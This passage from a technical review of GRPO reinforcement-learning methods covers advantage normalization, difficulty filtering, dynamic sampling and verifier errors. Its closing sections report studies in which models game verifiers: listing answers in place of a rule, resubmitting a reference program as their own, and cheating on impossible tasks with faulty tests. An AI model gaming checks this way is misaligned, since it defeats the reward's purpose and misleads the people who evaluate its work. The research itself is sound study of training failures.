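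From this they derive a faster guaranteed rate of convergence for GRPO than for the mean-only update. The proof assumes exact gradients, one correct answer per problem, and problems whose updates don't interfere with each other. They tested the last assumption in a real model and found that it held well early in training and less well later. The guarantee also requires the average σ to stay below 0.4, which is easy to satisfy because σ cannot exceed 0.5 and is zero for unanimous groups. Their smaller runs met this condition from the start, yet the division brought no visible benefit in the first 100 steps. They conclude that problems must also differ in pass rate before the division can help.

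### What the ablations found

Ge and colleagues isolated the effect of the division by comparing GRPO with an otherwise identical version that only subtracts the group mean. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on MATH. Wang and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO and RLOO on eight mathematics benchmarks. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 80 steps. *GDPO* (2026) trained a model to call external software, with one reward for a correct call and another for the required format.

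| Experiment | Accuracy with the division (%) | Accuracy without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues, 1.5B model, easier GSM8K problems | 97.2 | 95.1 |
| Ge and colleagues, 1.5B model, harder GSM8K problems | 87.1 | 84.2 |
| Ge and colleagues, 1.5B model, MATH level 2 | 58.3 | 54.1 |
| Ge and colleagues, 7B model, MATH levels 1 to 5 | 85.9 | 86.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, 0.5B model | 34.24 | 34.23 (Dr. GRPO), 34.75 (RLOO) |
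| Wang and colleagues, 3B model | 42.80 | 42.51 (Dr. GRPO), 43.05 (RLOO) |
| *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, 1B model | 52.6 | 52.9 and 54.4 (two runs of Dr. GRPO) |
| *GDPO*, 1.5B model, software calls | 30.18 | 29.26 |

The gains are clearest in Ge and colleagues' smaller model. They averaged three runs per method and used the learning rate that worked best for the mean-only version, so the comparison is a fair test of dividing by the standard deviation. The gap appeared between steps 100 and 300, as pass rates varied more across problems.

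The gap disappeared at seven billion parameters. Ge and colleagues point out that with groups of eight, the factor 1/σ lies between 2 and 3 in every mixed group, so the division can reweight one problem relative to another by at most 1.5 times. Their optimizer, AdamW, largely cancels any factor that all problems share. The 7B model already solved 68% of its training problems at the start, and the few that still gave a signal had similar pass rates. On a harder training set, the same model trained with the division scored about six points higher on AMC competition problems than the mean-only version, but that result comes from a single run.

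Wang and colleagues' results show roughly how noisy such comparisons are. They say their runs differed only in how advantages were computed. With groups of 16, RLOO's advantages are exactly 16/15 times Dr. GRPO's, so the two methods should perform almost identically, but their scores differ by about half a point at both model sizes. GRPO's score falls between the two each time, so these experiments show no effect of the division. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Dr. GRPO's lead over the standard method was about as large as the difference between its own two runs.

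A trainer can also keep the group mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which gives every problem in the batch the same factor. Studies directly conflict on whether this works better than dividing by the group's own standard deviation. In Ge and colleagues' experiments with the 1.5B model, the group's standard deviation did better by 1.1 to 2.6 points. In *Part I*, a comparison of common training techniques, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the reverse with base models of four and eight billion parameters. When they removed the standard deviation from a version that normalized over the whole batch, training became more stable on easy problems, where almost all rewards were soon equal, but changed little on hard ones. This second test supports caution about small denominators in general, but it doesn't isolate the effect of GRPO's division within each group.

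When answers are scored only as right or wrong, dividing by the standard deviation appears to have a small effect that depends on the mix of problems, which fits the 1.5-fold limit at G = 8. The effect can be larger with several rewards. In *GDPO*'s experiment, removing the division lowered accuracy by less than one point, but the model learned nothing from the format reward, and the share of answers in the correct format fell from 76% to zero. *GDPO*'s method, which normalizes each reward separately, scored higher than GRPO on both measures, with 32.81% accuracy and 80.66% correct format.

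## How trainers filter problems by difficulty and handle unanimous groups

A unanimous group takes as much compute to generate as a mixed one but gives no reward signal. Trainers can avoid such groups by choosing problems carefully, or change the advantage formula so that the groups give a signal.

### Filtering before training

The simplest method is to run the starting model several times on each problem and keep the problems whose measured pass rate falls within a chosen band. *VeriGraph* (2026), a recipe for training data-analysis agents, uses eight attempts per problem and keeps pass rates from 10% to 80%, which means one to six passes. But the model will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time on a problem with a true pass rate of 10%, and will pass at least seven about half the time on one with a true pass rate of 80%, so this filter drops many problems that belong in the band.

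*QUBRIC* (2026) uses a narrower band, from 20% to 50%. It trains on open-ended requests, which a language model grades against a list of criteria. Its reason for the upper limit is that the model learns easy requests almost immediately. At the lower end, rewards are sparse and the data are "disproportionately noisy". *QUBRIC* also tested two other bands:

| Pass rates kept | Training examples | ArenaHard, hard | ArenaHard, creative | PLawBench |
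|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| 10–30% | 3,500 | 69.9 | 35.1 | 41.7 |
| 20–50% | 8,000 | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| 40–60% | 7,600 | 70.3 | 37.1 | 42.9 |

Training on the hardest band gave the worst results on both ArenaHard tests, but that band also contained less than half as many examples as the others. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether difficulty or lack of data caused this.

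Filtering problems by difficulty itself requires sampling. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) reduces this sampling by stopping after one success when the only requirement is that the model can solve the problem at all. For questions that need expensive web searches, it estimates difficulty more cheaply from a strong model's answers and keeps the questions that this model rarely gets right.

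Measured pass rates also go out of date as the model improves. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* therefore filters only part of its data with the starting model and the rest during training, using newer versions of the model. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) selects problems in two stages, first from their past results and then with a check on the current model. Most of the problems that passed the first stage and failed the second were relatively easy, which suggests that the model had improved since those results were recorded.

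### Dynamic sampling

*DAPO* avoids outdated measurements by filtering at every training step, on the answers it has just generated. Its procedure, called dynamic sampling, works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of problems and sample G answers to each. *DAPO* uses G = 16.
2. Check the answers, and discard every group in which all of them or none of them are correct.
3. Add the remaining groups to a buffer.
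4. If the buffer is not yet full, go back to step 1 with new problems. *DAPO*'s target is 512 problems.
5. Once the buffer is full, compute the advantages and update the model.

*DAPO* doesn't report how many extra answers this takes, but the number depends on the share of unanimous groups, u. The trainer has to generate 1/(1 − u) groups on average for each one it keeps. With the shares that Bay and Yearick calculated for Big-Math, that would be about 1.8 groups (14 answers) at G = 8 and about 1.5 groups (24 answers) at G = 16. In the tool-calling experiments of Liu, Qian and colleagues, where four in five problems gave no signal, it would be five groups.

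*DAPO* notes that if training has to wait for the longest answers in a batch anyway, generating more answers alongside them adds little delay. In its experiments, dynamic sampling reached the same performance in fewer steps, and total training time hardly changed.

*DAPO* added its techniques one at a time when training a 32-billion-parameter model. Dynamic sampling came last and gave the largest single gain, raising the score on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%. The other techniques were already in place, so this result doesn't show how much dynamic sampling would add to plain GRPO. Dynamic sampling also improves each update partly by generating more answers.

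Zhang, Han and colleagues removed that advantage by giving DAPO and GRPO the same number of generated answers. On five mathematics benchmarks, DAPO averaged 34.05% and GRPO 34.01% with a 1.5B model, and 47.5% and 46.9% with a 7B model. On programming tasks, DAPO scored 25.2% and GRPO 23.8%. The comparison covers DAPO's other changes as well as its sampling. It suggests that much of DAPO's benefit per training step comes from the additional answers.

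*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling at G = 8 increased the compute needed without improving accuracy. But the paper describes dynamic sampling as removing individual correct answers from a group, whereas DAPO discards whole groups, so the result may be for a different method.

### How dynamic sampling changes the update

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes dynamic sampling for discarding most groups from hard problems and thereby "biasing training toward a narrow band of mid-difficulty problems". Hard problems do remain rare in the batches. However, plain GRPO has the same bias. If a problem produces a mixed group one time in three, GRPO gets a signal from it one time in three, and dynamic sampling keeps its group one time in three. Replacing the discarded groups multiplies every problem's average contribution by the same factor,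 1/(1 − u). The average update keeps its direction and becomes less noisy. (This assumes that every kept group counts equally and that there is no penalty for drifting from a reference model.)

Discarding mixed groups, however, does change which problems the model learns from. *ReNCE* (2026) keeps a problem at a given step only if the model solves it at least once and in no more than half of its attempts. It also permanently removes any problem with a measured pass rate above 0.8. The upper limit of 0.5 worked significantly better than discarding only unanimous groups, although *ReNCE* tested it with its own training method rather than GRPO. Once a problem is permanently removed, the trainer won't notice if the model later forgets how to solve it.

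Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes dynamic sampling at a much larger scale. Each training step uses 1,568 problems with 16 answers each, about 25,000 answers, and a sampler drops groups whose answers all pass or all fail. The advantage is the reward minus the group mean, without division by the standard deviation.

The MiMo team mixes programming, general tool use, design and other tasks, which differ greatly in how often they produce usable groups. To keep the mixture fixed, the system divides the target number of groups from each source by that source's recent acceptance rate. If one in four of a source's groups is usable, the system generates four groups for each one it needs. Hard or nearly solved sources therefore have more influence than they would under simple dynamic sampling.

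Collecting groups as they finish can introduce another bias. The MiMo team found that shorter attempts tend to finish first, which skews the first batch after a restart even when every source has supplied its quota. So the system reuses stored groups from slow sources in that first batch.

| Recipe | When it measures pass rates | Pass rates it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| *VeriGraph* | Before training | 10% to 80% |
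| *QUBRIC* | Before training | 20% to 50% |
| *DAPO* | At every step | Above 0% and below 100% |
| *MiMo-V2.6* | At every step | Above 0% and below 100% |
| *ReNCE* | At every step | Above 0% and up to 50% |

### More samples for uncertain problems

Dynamic sampling replaces a failed problem with a different one. A trainer can instead keep trying the same problem. Zhang, Han and colleagues do this with a method called AERO, short for Adaptive Efficient Rollout Optimization. It has an average budget of 16 answers per problem and spends eight of them on a first look. What happens next depends on the result:

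- If no answer is correct, AERO samples two more at a time until one succeeds or the shared budget runs out. After a success, it trains on one correct answer and one wrong one.
- If one to three answers are correct, it keeps them and an equal number of wrong answers.
- If four to seven are correct, it keeps the whole group.
- If a group is still unanimous, it keeps four answers and replaces the group mean with an estimate that is never exactly 0 or 1.

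For c correct answers out of n, that estimate is (c + 1)/(n + 2), which is the expected pass rate after seeing the results if all pass rates were equally likely beforehand. With eight correct answers out of eight, the estimate is 0.9, so each answer gets a centred reward of +0.1. With 16 wrong answers out of 16, it is 1/18, so each answer gets a centred reward of about −0.06.

AERO reduced the share of all-fail problems from 33.6% under GRPO to 26.1% with the 1.5B model, and from 24.4% to 17.8% with the 7B model. It also cut the total computation per step roughly in half, because its updates use an average of 4.6 answers per problem instead of 16. Generating answers took as much computation as before.

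With AERO, average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks rose only from 34.0% to 34.5% for the 1.5B model, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.28), and from 46.9% to 48.0% for the 7B model (p = 0.05). The gain on programming tasks was clearer, from 23.8% to 26.4%. AERO also did better than GRPO with half the usual group size, which took longer per step and scored 32.1% with the 1.5B model. In a separate test, adding only the adjusted mean to GRPO raised accuracy from 31.8% to 32.2%, so most of AERO's benefit probably comes from its other changes.

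Trimming a group of sampled answers gives rare successes more weight. A lone correct answer among 16 has a multiplier σ of 0.24 in GRPO's update. If the trainer keeps that answer and only one of the wrong ones, the multiplier rises to 0.5, the same as for any even split. The problem counts about twice as much, which helps if the correct answer came from sound reasoning but does harm if it was a lucky guess or a verifier error. Adaptive sampling can spend the most computation on broken problems, where the verifier will never accept an answer and the extra attempts are wasted.

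### Scoring against a fixed reference

A trainer can also drop the group comparison. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives every correct answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong answer −1, regardless of how the rest of the group scored. Training then makes all the answers in an all-fail group less likely. Since probabilities add up to 1, lowering the total probability of wrong answers raises the probability of correct ones.

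Nie and colleagues turn this into a proof. Let q = 1 − p be the probability that an answer is wrong. The average of ∇ log π(y | x) over the wrong answers is ∇ log q, the direction that makes wrong answers more likely. An advantage of −1 reverses it, giving −∇ log q = ∇p / q. All G answers are wrong with probability q^G, so all-fail groups contribute on average

q^G · ∇p / q = q^(G−1) ∇p = (1/G) ∇(1 − q^G)

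If each attempt fails with probability q, the probability of at least one success in G attempts is 1 − q^G. Making failures less likely therefore raises the chance that the next group will contain a correct answer.

This result covers only all-fail groups. Over all groups, the rule amounts to subtracting a constant 0.5 from the reward and doubling the result. Its average update is 2∇p, which has the same direction as the average update from a mean-only method. The mean-only method gets all of its signal from mixed groups, whereas at a pass rate of 0.05 and G = 8, about 35% of the fixed-reference update comes from all-fail groups. The fixed-reference method therefore uses more groups to produce the same average update direction, but it also adds noise. At this pass rate, subtracting 0.5 pushes wrong answers down ten times as hard as subtracting the true pass rate would.

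If the pass rate is exactly 0 and cannot rise, its gradient ∇p is 0 and only the noise remains. Every response gets −1, including an "I don't know" and a correct solution that a faulty verifier rejects.

Nie and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K for 200 steps:

| Group size and test | Fixed reference | Group mean with division |
|---|---|---|
| G = 4, GSM8K | 73.8% | 28.4% |
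| G = 8, GSM8K | 85.8% | 81.7% |
| G = 4, MATH-500 | 36.8% | 31.8% |
| G = 8, MATH-500 | 29.3% | 32.3% |

The 45-point gain at G = 4 is hard to interpret. The untrained model scored 25.5% in the main test but 81.4% in a separate test on 200 GSM8K questions, which used random sampling instead of always choosing the most likely token. Nie and colleagues don't explain the difference. In the separate test, the fixed reference led by a much smaller margin, 93.2% to 85.3%. Scoring in the main test relied on finding the answer after a particular marker, so part of the gain there may come from the model learning to present answers in the expected format.

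Increasing the group size to eight removed most of the gap on GSM8K and reversed it on MATH-500. The fixed reference also gave unstable results. Its three MATH-500 runs at G = 8 scored 43.4%, 21.4% and 23.2%, while the other method's runs stayed between 32.0% and 32.8%. A weaker two-billion-parameter model did not improve with the fixed reference.

Nie and colleagues call their comparison method "DrGRPO", but their version divides by the standard deviation. The experiment therefore changes the baseline and the division at once and cannot separate their effects. Nie and colleagues also did not compare the fixed reference with dynamic sampling.

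### Penalizing confident failures

Feng and colleagues keep the comparison within the group but give wrong answers different rewards. In their method, LENS (Likelihood Estimation with Negative Samples), the penalty for a wrong answer grows with the model's confidence in it. They measure confidence by the average probability of the answer's tokens, using a geometric mean so that long answers don't automatically appear less confident. If c is this average and c_max is the highest value in an all-fail group, a wrong answer's reward is

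r = −(1/G) · c / (2c_max − c)

The most confident wrong answer gets −1/G, and less confident ones get penalties closer to 0. The method then subtracts the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation, and multiplies the group's contribution by 0.25 because this signal is weaker than a verifier's.

Suppose four wrong answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Their rewards are −0.25, −0.25, −0.20 and −0.125. Subtracting the mean gives advantages of about −0.044, −0.044, +0.006 and +0.081. Training therefore makes the two least confident answers more likely, although both are wrong. Feng and colleagues intend this to encourage exploration by moving the model away from the wrong answers it is most confident in.

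With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LENS raised accuracy on MATH from GRPO's 54.1% to 56.6%, averaged over two runs. The chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts rose from 72.7% to 75.3%. A three-billion-parameter Qwen model gained between 1.5 and 2 points on both measures.

LENS also adjusts the rewards of wrong answers in mixed groups, so Feng and colleagues tested the two changes separately. On another training set, GRPO scored 56.9%. Changing only mixed groups gave 57.4%, changing only all-fail groups gave 58.1%, and changing both gave 58.6%. Most of the gain seems to come from all-fail groups, but these differences are small and each comes from a single run.

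This formula measures confidence as the probability of the text, which can differ from the model's confidence that its answer is correct. A wrong solution in unusual wording gets a smaller penalty than the same solution in familiar wording. A stock phrase such as "I don't know" may have very probable tokens, and the method would then penalize it more than a wrong calculation with less probable tokens.

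*MiMo-V2.6* describes a way to get a signal from all-correct groups. For some programming tasks with high pass rates, a grading model scores the quality of the code and the way the agent worked. The system multiplies both scores by the test result. Passing solutions can then earn different rewards, but failures still get 0, so all-fail groups still provide no signal.

### What a filter removes

Trainers who filter problems only by pass rate cannot tell why a model always fails a problem, or whether a pass rate of 1 comes from mastery or from a test that is too weak.

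Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that most of the sampled SWE-Gym tasks that the model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes. Dropping never-solved tasks would remove 57 of the 142 sampled tasks with such tests, or 40%, but those 57 had almost no effect on training because attempts at them almost never earned a reward. The filter would keep the other 85, which the model sometimes passed and which supplied nearly all of the 482 mixed groups from faulty tasks. When a test in a mixed group rejects a correct fix, training makes that fix less likely.

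Filtering out never-solved tasks also removes sound ones that the model could learn. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained on the cleaned data, the model earned an average reward of 7.6% on never-solved tasks that had passed the audit, compared with 0.8% on the faulty ones. This difference appeared even though the people and models judging the tests had not seen the pass rates.

Other audits cover whole datasets rather than never-solved items, but they show how common faulty problems can be:

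- *Teach Me After You Learn It* (2026) had two language models check multiple-choice science questions. Of 720 physics questions for training, it corrected 90 and removed 106. It removed questions whenever the two models disagreed, so some of the 106 may have been sound. In biology it removed only three questions.
- *Questioning the Questions* (2026) examined 2,240 training questions that a model had written for itself. It judged 1,317 of them invalid, or 59%. The commonest faults were contradictions (29%), questions with no solution (27%) and ambiguity (24%).
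- *TinyV* (2025) looked at correct answers that an automatic checker had marked wrong. In two training runs, 47% and 51% of the problems had at least one such answer by the end. Using a language model as the judge reduced the share of all-wrong groups, so some of the apparent failures came from the checker.

A filter that sets a maximum pass rate but no minimum can increase the share of faulty problems in the data. If a trainer keeps every question that a strong model usually gets wrong, questions with incorrect answer keys will easily get through. A minimum pass rate guards against this, but also excludes hard problems that the model might later learn to solve.

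The MiMo team tries to find the reason for a failure instead of relying on the pass rate. A coding agent attempts each task four times. A second agent reads the task, the tests and all four attempts, judges which solutions are correct, and compares its verdicts with the test results. If a solution that looks correct fails, the tests may be too strict or the test run may have broken down. If a solution that looks wrong passes, the tests may be too weak. This takes more work than counting passes, and its reliability depends on the second agent's judgment.

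*DAPO* reduces checking errors by rewriting mathematics problems so that every answer is an integer. If the original answer is 11 − 2√6, for example, the new problem gives its form as k − m√n and asks for k + m + n, which is 19. Because every answer is an integer, "no solution" is never the expected answer in the resulting set of 17,000 problems.

### Filtering and abstention

No paper in this literature appears to directly compare abstention or calibration with and without difficulty filtering. *DAPO*, Zhang, Han and colleagues, Nie and colleagues, and Feng and colleagues all judge their methods by accuracy or by the chance of success in several attempts. Higher scores on these measures don't show whether a model has gotten better at recognizing problems it cannot solve.

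With a correctness-only reward, discarding all-fail groups should have little direct effect on abstention, because those groups give no reward signal. The effect could be larger if the trainer includes unsolvable problems and accepts "this has no answer" as correct. If the starting model never gives that response, its pass rate on these problems is 0, so filtering out problems the model always fails before training would remove the examples meant to teach the response.

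The exact rule also matters when trainers reward abstention. *DAPO* counts correct answers and discards a group if there are none. Under a three-way reward, this rule would discard a group of seven wrong answers and one "I don't know", even though the rewards differ and so give a signal. To keep that signal, trainers have to discard only groups whose rewards are all equal.

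## What a rare success on a hard or impossible problem teaches

Suppose a model attempts a hard geometry problem eight times. In seven attempts, it works through the angles but makes a mistake and gets the wrong answer. In the eighth, it writes "40" with no working and happens to be right. A correctness-only reward gives the guess 1 and the reasoned attempts 0, which GRPO turns into advantages of +2.65 for the guess and −0.38 for each reasoned attempt.

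Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Training therefore makes the guess more likely, along with the features that set it apart from the other seven answers, such as the number 40, its brevity and its lack of working. It also makes the sound steps in the failed attempts less likely. The number is no use on other problems, but the habit of answering without working can carry over to them because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. When this problem appears again, 40 is still right, so a memorized guess keeps earning the reward.

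A method that only subtracts the mean would move the model in the same direction, with advantages of +0.875 and −0.125, and PPO with an accurate value estimate would also favour the guess. The correctness-only reward is therefore enough to reinforce the guess, and dividing by the standard deviation only gives the group more weight relative to other groups. The original GRPO objective also divides each answer's contribution by its length, so each token of a five-token guess gets 100 times the push of a token in a 500-token solution with the same advantage.

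### How many successes are guesses

Wang and colleagues call the part of the learning signal that comes from guessing the "spurious advantage". They split the pass rate into two parts:

p = p_r + (1 − p_r) · p_g

Here p_r is the probability that the model reaches the right answer by reasoning, and p_g is the probability that it hits the answer some other way when reasoning fails. For a random choice among four options, p_g is 0.25. For a random whole number from −10 to 10, it is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The formula then gives the share of correct answers that come from reasoning:

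| Chance of solving the problem by reasoning | Share reasoned, four options | Share reasoned, whole number from −10 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 10% | 31% | 70% |
| 1% | 4% | 18% |

The harder the problem, the more likely a success was luck. If the model cannot solve the problem at all, every accepted answer comes from a guess, cheating or a verifier error.

Guessing can also work on problems that aren't multiple-choice. Wang and colleagues sorted about 7,400 MATH training problems by the form of their answers and found that 56% had answers from a limited set, such as simple fractions or whole numbers from −100 to 100. A model that always answered "2" would get 2.69% of the problems right. The share of problems with answers from the limited set was lower at the top difficulty level (46%) than at the lowest (69%).

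### Training on hard problems alone

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tested what problems of different difficulty do to a model. The researchers sorted MATH problems by the untrained model's results in eight attempts, then trained on each subset with GRPO and groups of eight. Easy problems are those the model always solved, and hard problems are those it never solved. The study defines medium problems in two ways, once as all those solved at least once and once without the always-solved ones. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

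| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.91 | 36.13 | 21.30 |
| Easy | 33.57 | 42.99 | 20.80 |
| Medium | 38.08 | 47.64 | 21.29 |
| Hard | 31.88 | 35.45 | 19.74 |
| All | 37.63 | 46.68 | 20.81 |

Training on medium problems gave the best result for each model, although no subset improved the DeepSeek model, which had already had instruction training. The lead over the full dataset is small, and one of the five benchmarks, the 2024 AIME, has only 30 questions, so a single question moves the average by 0.67 points. Training on hard problems made little difference to the two Qwen models. One finished a point higher than it started, and the other finished slightly lower.

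A model that failed a problem eight times will mostly produce all-fail groups on it, so these averages show little about what happens after a success. The researchers therefore also trained the 1.5B model on one problem at a time, using ten problems of each difficulty. The untrained model averaged 31.14 in this comparison.

| Difficulty of the single training problem | Average over ten runs | Worst run | Best run |
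|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 35.10 | 33.37 | 36.18 |
| Medium | 35.51 | 33.94 | 37.58 |
| Hard | 32.61 | 26.02 | 39.84 |

The hard average of 32.61 combines very different outcomes. On three of the ten hard problems, the model never earned a measurable reward, and its benchmark average barely changed. On the other seven, it came to solve the training problem almost every time, but its benchmark average ranged from 26.02 to 39.84. A high reward on a hard problem was therefore weak evidence that the model had learned anything useful.

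Only two of the ten hard problems left the model's five-benchmark average lower than before training, though others lowered its score on individual benchmarks. The study nonetheless describes many of them as sharply harmful. The hard problem with the best result started with a training reward of 0.43. A problem with a true pass rate of 43% would fail eight times in a row only about 1% of the time, so this one had probably landed in the hard group by chance. The next-best hard problem gave 35.52, about the same as an average medium one.

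### The answer-only shortcut

One harmful run resembles the lucky guess among eight. The training problem asked for an angle, and a proper solution required using a pair of parallel lines, a 130° angle and a right angle. The model sometimes wrote only the final answer, 40, and the verifier accepted it.

Over 58 training steps, the average response on the benchmarks shrank from 511 tokens to 46, with most of the fall in the first 20 steps. Accuracy fell later, from 65.0% to 48.4% on MATH-500 and from 39.8% to 25.3% on a set of AMC competition problems. The model had learned to skip its working on problems in general. Because length fell before accuracy, the researchers suggest monitoring length as an early warning.

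They attribute such damage partly to group-relative normalization, which they say can amplify accidental successes. But they used GRPO in every run and varied only the training problem, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the reward from that of the group mean or the standard deviation. The GRPO objective they give also divides by answer length, which would favour a correct answer without working over one that shows it.

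### What each difficulty strengthened inside the model

The researchers examined the trained models with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, each of which tends to respond to particular words or ideas. They trained the autoencoder on one layer of the model that had learned from all the problems, then used the same features to compare the other models.

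In the one-problem runs, easy problems strengthened features that respond to the equals sign in short calculations and to statements such as "There are 9 such numbers". Medium problems strengthened features for steps in a solution, such as "substituting" and "simplifying". Hard problems strengthened features for words such as "therefore", "so" and "is", which appear in long explanations whether or not the argument is valid.

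Training on the whole hard subset suppressed the most reasoning features, but 35 features grew only under this training, compared with five that grew only with easy problems and four only with medium ones. A few of the 35 respond to the language of proof, such as "assume" and "implies". The researchers consider most of the others statistical artefacts. They label features by the words that activate or follow from them, so the results are better evidence about the model's writing style than about the quality of its reasoning.

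### Correct answers that lead nowhere

A rare success can also have almost no effect. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) followed problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. They call a problem unlearnable if the model answered it correctly at least once during training but still solved it in less than 10% of 32 attempts at the end. A problem whose solve rate rose from 1% to 9% would still count as unlearnable.

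They trained each model three times and counted a problem as unlearnable or learned only if all three runs agreed. The percentages are shares of the initially hard problems:

| Model | Learned | Unlearnable | No correct answer in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |

Chen and colleagues tested whether the model failed to improve on the unlearnable problems because it produced too few correct answers to them. They sampled 32 answers per problem and built each group from one correct answer and seven wrong ones, reusing an earlier correct answer if the model had not produced a new one. This gave the correct answer an advantage of +2.65 on every problem. The model still improved on the learnable problems, though more slowly than before, and still did not improve on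 the unlearnable ones. A large advantage for a lone correct answer was therefore not enough for learning, and it cannot explain why the model improved on only one kind of problem.

Chen and colleagues tried other remedies, which also failed on the unlearnable problems. They trained on those problems alone with groups of 64, loosened the clipping, and removed the penalty for drifting from the reference model. They also had the smallest model imitate correct solutions from a larger one, which helped only with the learnable problems.

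Chen and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade the reasoning behind correct answers to 100 learnable and 100 unlearnable problems on a scale from 0 to 5. Before training, the reasoning was already worse on the unlearnable problems. Training widened the gap because it improved the reasoning on the learnable problems much more.

In one problem, the model had to find the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and x, y and z are not negative. It described the region as a flat square, gave two of the corners negative coordinates, calculated an area of 256 and multiplied it by an unexplained 1/8 to get 32, the correct answer. Training the model to make this response more likely would not help it find the volume of any other region.

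Chen and colleagues also compared the parameter changes that would make correct answers more likely on different problems. For easy problems, these changes pointed in similar directions, so practice on one helped with the others. For unlearnable problems, they had little in common with the changes for any other problem. The researchers conclude that the model represents these problems badly before reinforcement learning begins. Their results fit this explanation, but they did not show that repairing the representation makes the problems learnable.

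Chen and colleagues tried to help the model by having GPT-5 write similar problems and break the originals into smaller ones. The model learned the smaller problems well but still failed to combine them. Training first on everything except the unlearnable problems did not help either. When they trained for longer, the reward on some unlearnable problems rose sharply, but accuracy on the validation problems fell at the same time. This resembles the harmful one-problem runs, where the model mastered the training problem and got worse at others.

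### Wrong answer keys and unreliable verifiers

When the answer key is wrong, the rare success can be the only incorrect answer in the group. One harmful example in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* concerns a man who takes nine pills a day for 14 days. Four of each day's pills cost $1.50 each, and the other five cost $5.50 more each. The correct total is $574, but the key lists 41, the cost of a single day. If seven answers reach 574 and one stops at 41, GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of −0.38 and the unfinished one +2.65. The error is repeated each time training returns to the problem.

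Errors that strike at random do less harm, at least in theory. Suppose the verifier rejects a fraction a of correct answers and accepts a fraction b of wrong ones, whatever those answers contain. The measured pass rate q is then

q = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p) = b + (1 − a − b)p

and its gradient is (1 − a − b)∇p. As long as a and b add up to less than 1, a mean-only method still moves the model towards correct answers on average, only more slowly. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much the problem counts but, in large groups, leaves that average direction alone.

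However, the individual updates become much less reliable on hard problems. If a verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers and never rejects a correct one, 98% of the answers it accepts are correct on a problem with a true pass rate of 50%, but only 34% are correct on a problem with a true pass rate of 1%. So when training on a small group of answers to the harder problem reinforces anything, it usually reinforces an error.

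Real verifiers often repeat the same mistake, and a model can learn to exploit it. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied puzzles that ask for a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". A weak verifier checked only whether the answer labelled the given trains correctly, so it also accepted a list of the eastbound trains. A strict verifier renamed the trains before checking, so it rejected such lists but still accepted correct rules.

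Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model with the same method, one against each verifier. After about 250 steps, the model trained with the weak verifier began to receive higher rewards than the strict verifier would have given. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of a possible 10, while it stayed near zero for the model trained with the strict verifier. Only the verifier differed between the runs, so the experiment isolates the reward as the cause. Both runs used the same advantage formula, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would have learned the shortcut more slowly with a different one.

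Helff and colleagues also found more shortcuts on harder puzzles when they tested existing models, with 458 on the harder half and 40 on the easier half. Most came from one small model, GPT-5 nano, while the larger GPT-5 produced only four. This pattern fits a model resorting to listing when it cannot find the rule, but the tests don't show how these models came to do this.

### Tasks that only cheating can pass

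If a model can't do a task honestly but can trick the verifier, all its successes come from cheating. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) describe a case of this in *Kevin*, where they trained models to write fast programs for graphics processors. A correct program earned 0.3 plus its speed relative to a reference version, and an incorrect program earned 0. An early seven-billion-parameter model often submitted the reference version as its own. Baronio and colleagues write that such programs were likely the only ones to earn a reward, and that advantage normalization then reinforced them disproportionately.

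The paper's main text reports no run without the normalization, so it doesn't test this explanation. A copy that runs as fast as the reference earns about 1.3. If it is the only success among 16 attempts, dividing by the standard deviation raises its advantage from +1.22 to +3.87. Even without that division, the reward favours the copy, which is the only attempt that training makes more likely. Copying would also earn more than some honest successes, since a correct original program that runs at half the reference speed earns 0.8.

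Baronio and colleagues addressed the problem by switching to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model, which could earn rewards honestly. That model still sometimes rewrote only the simple parts of a program and left the difficult part unchanged, so they added stricter checks that gave such answers 0. These remedies changed how often the model succeeded honestly and how its answers were rewarded, so they should work whether or not the normalization caused the problem.

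In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) deliberately trained a model on impossible tasks. They used GRPO to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, following the design of *ImpossibleBench*. The prompt hinted at ways to cheat, so the first success did not depend on a rare accident. In some runs the model never learned to cheat, but in the rest it was cheating on nearly every attempt by the end of training, which lasted only 24 steps.

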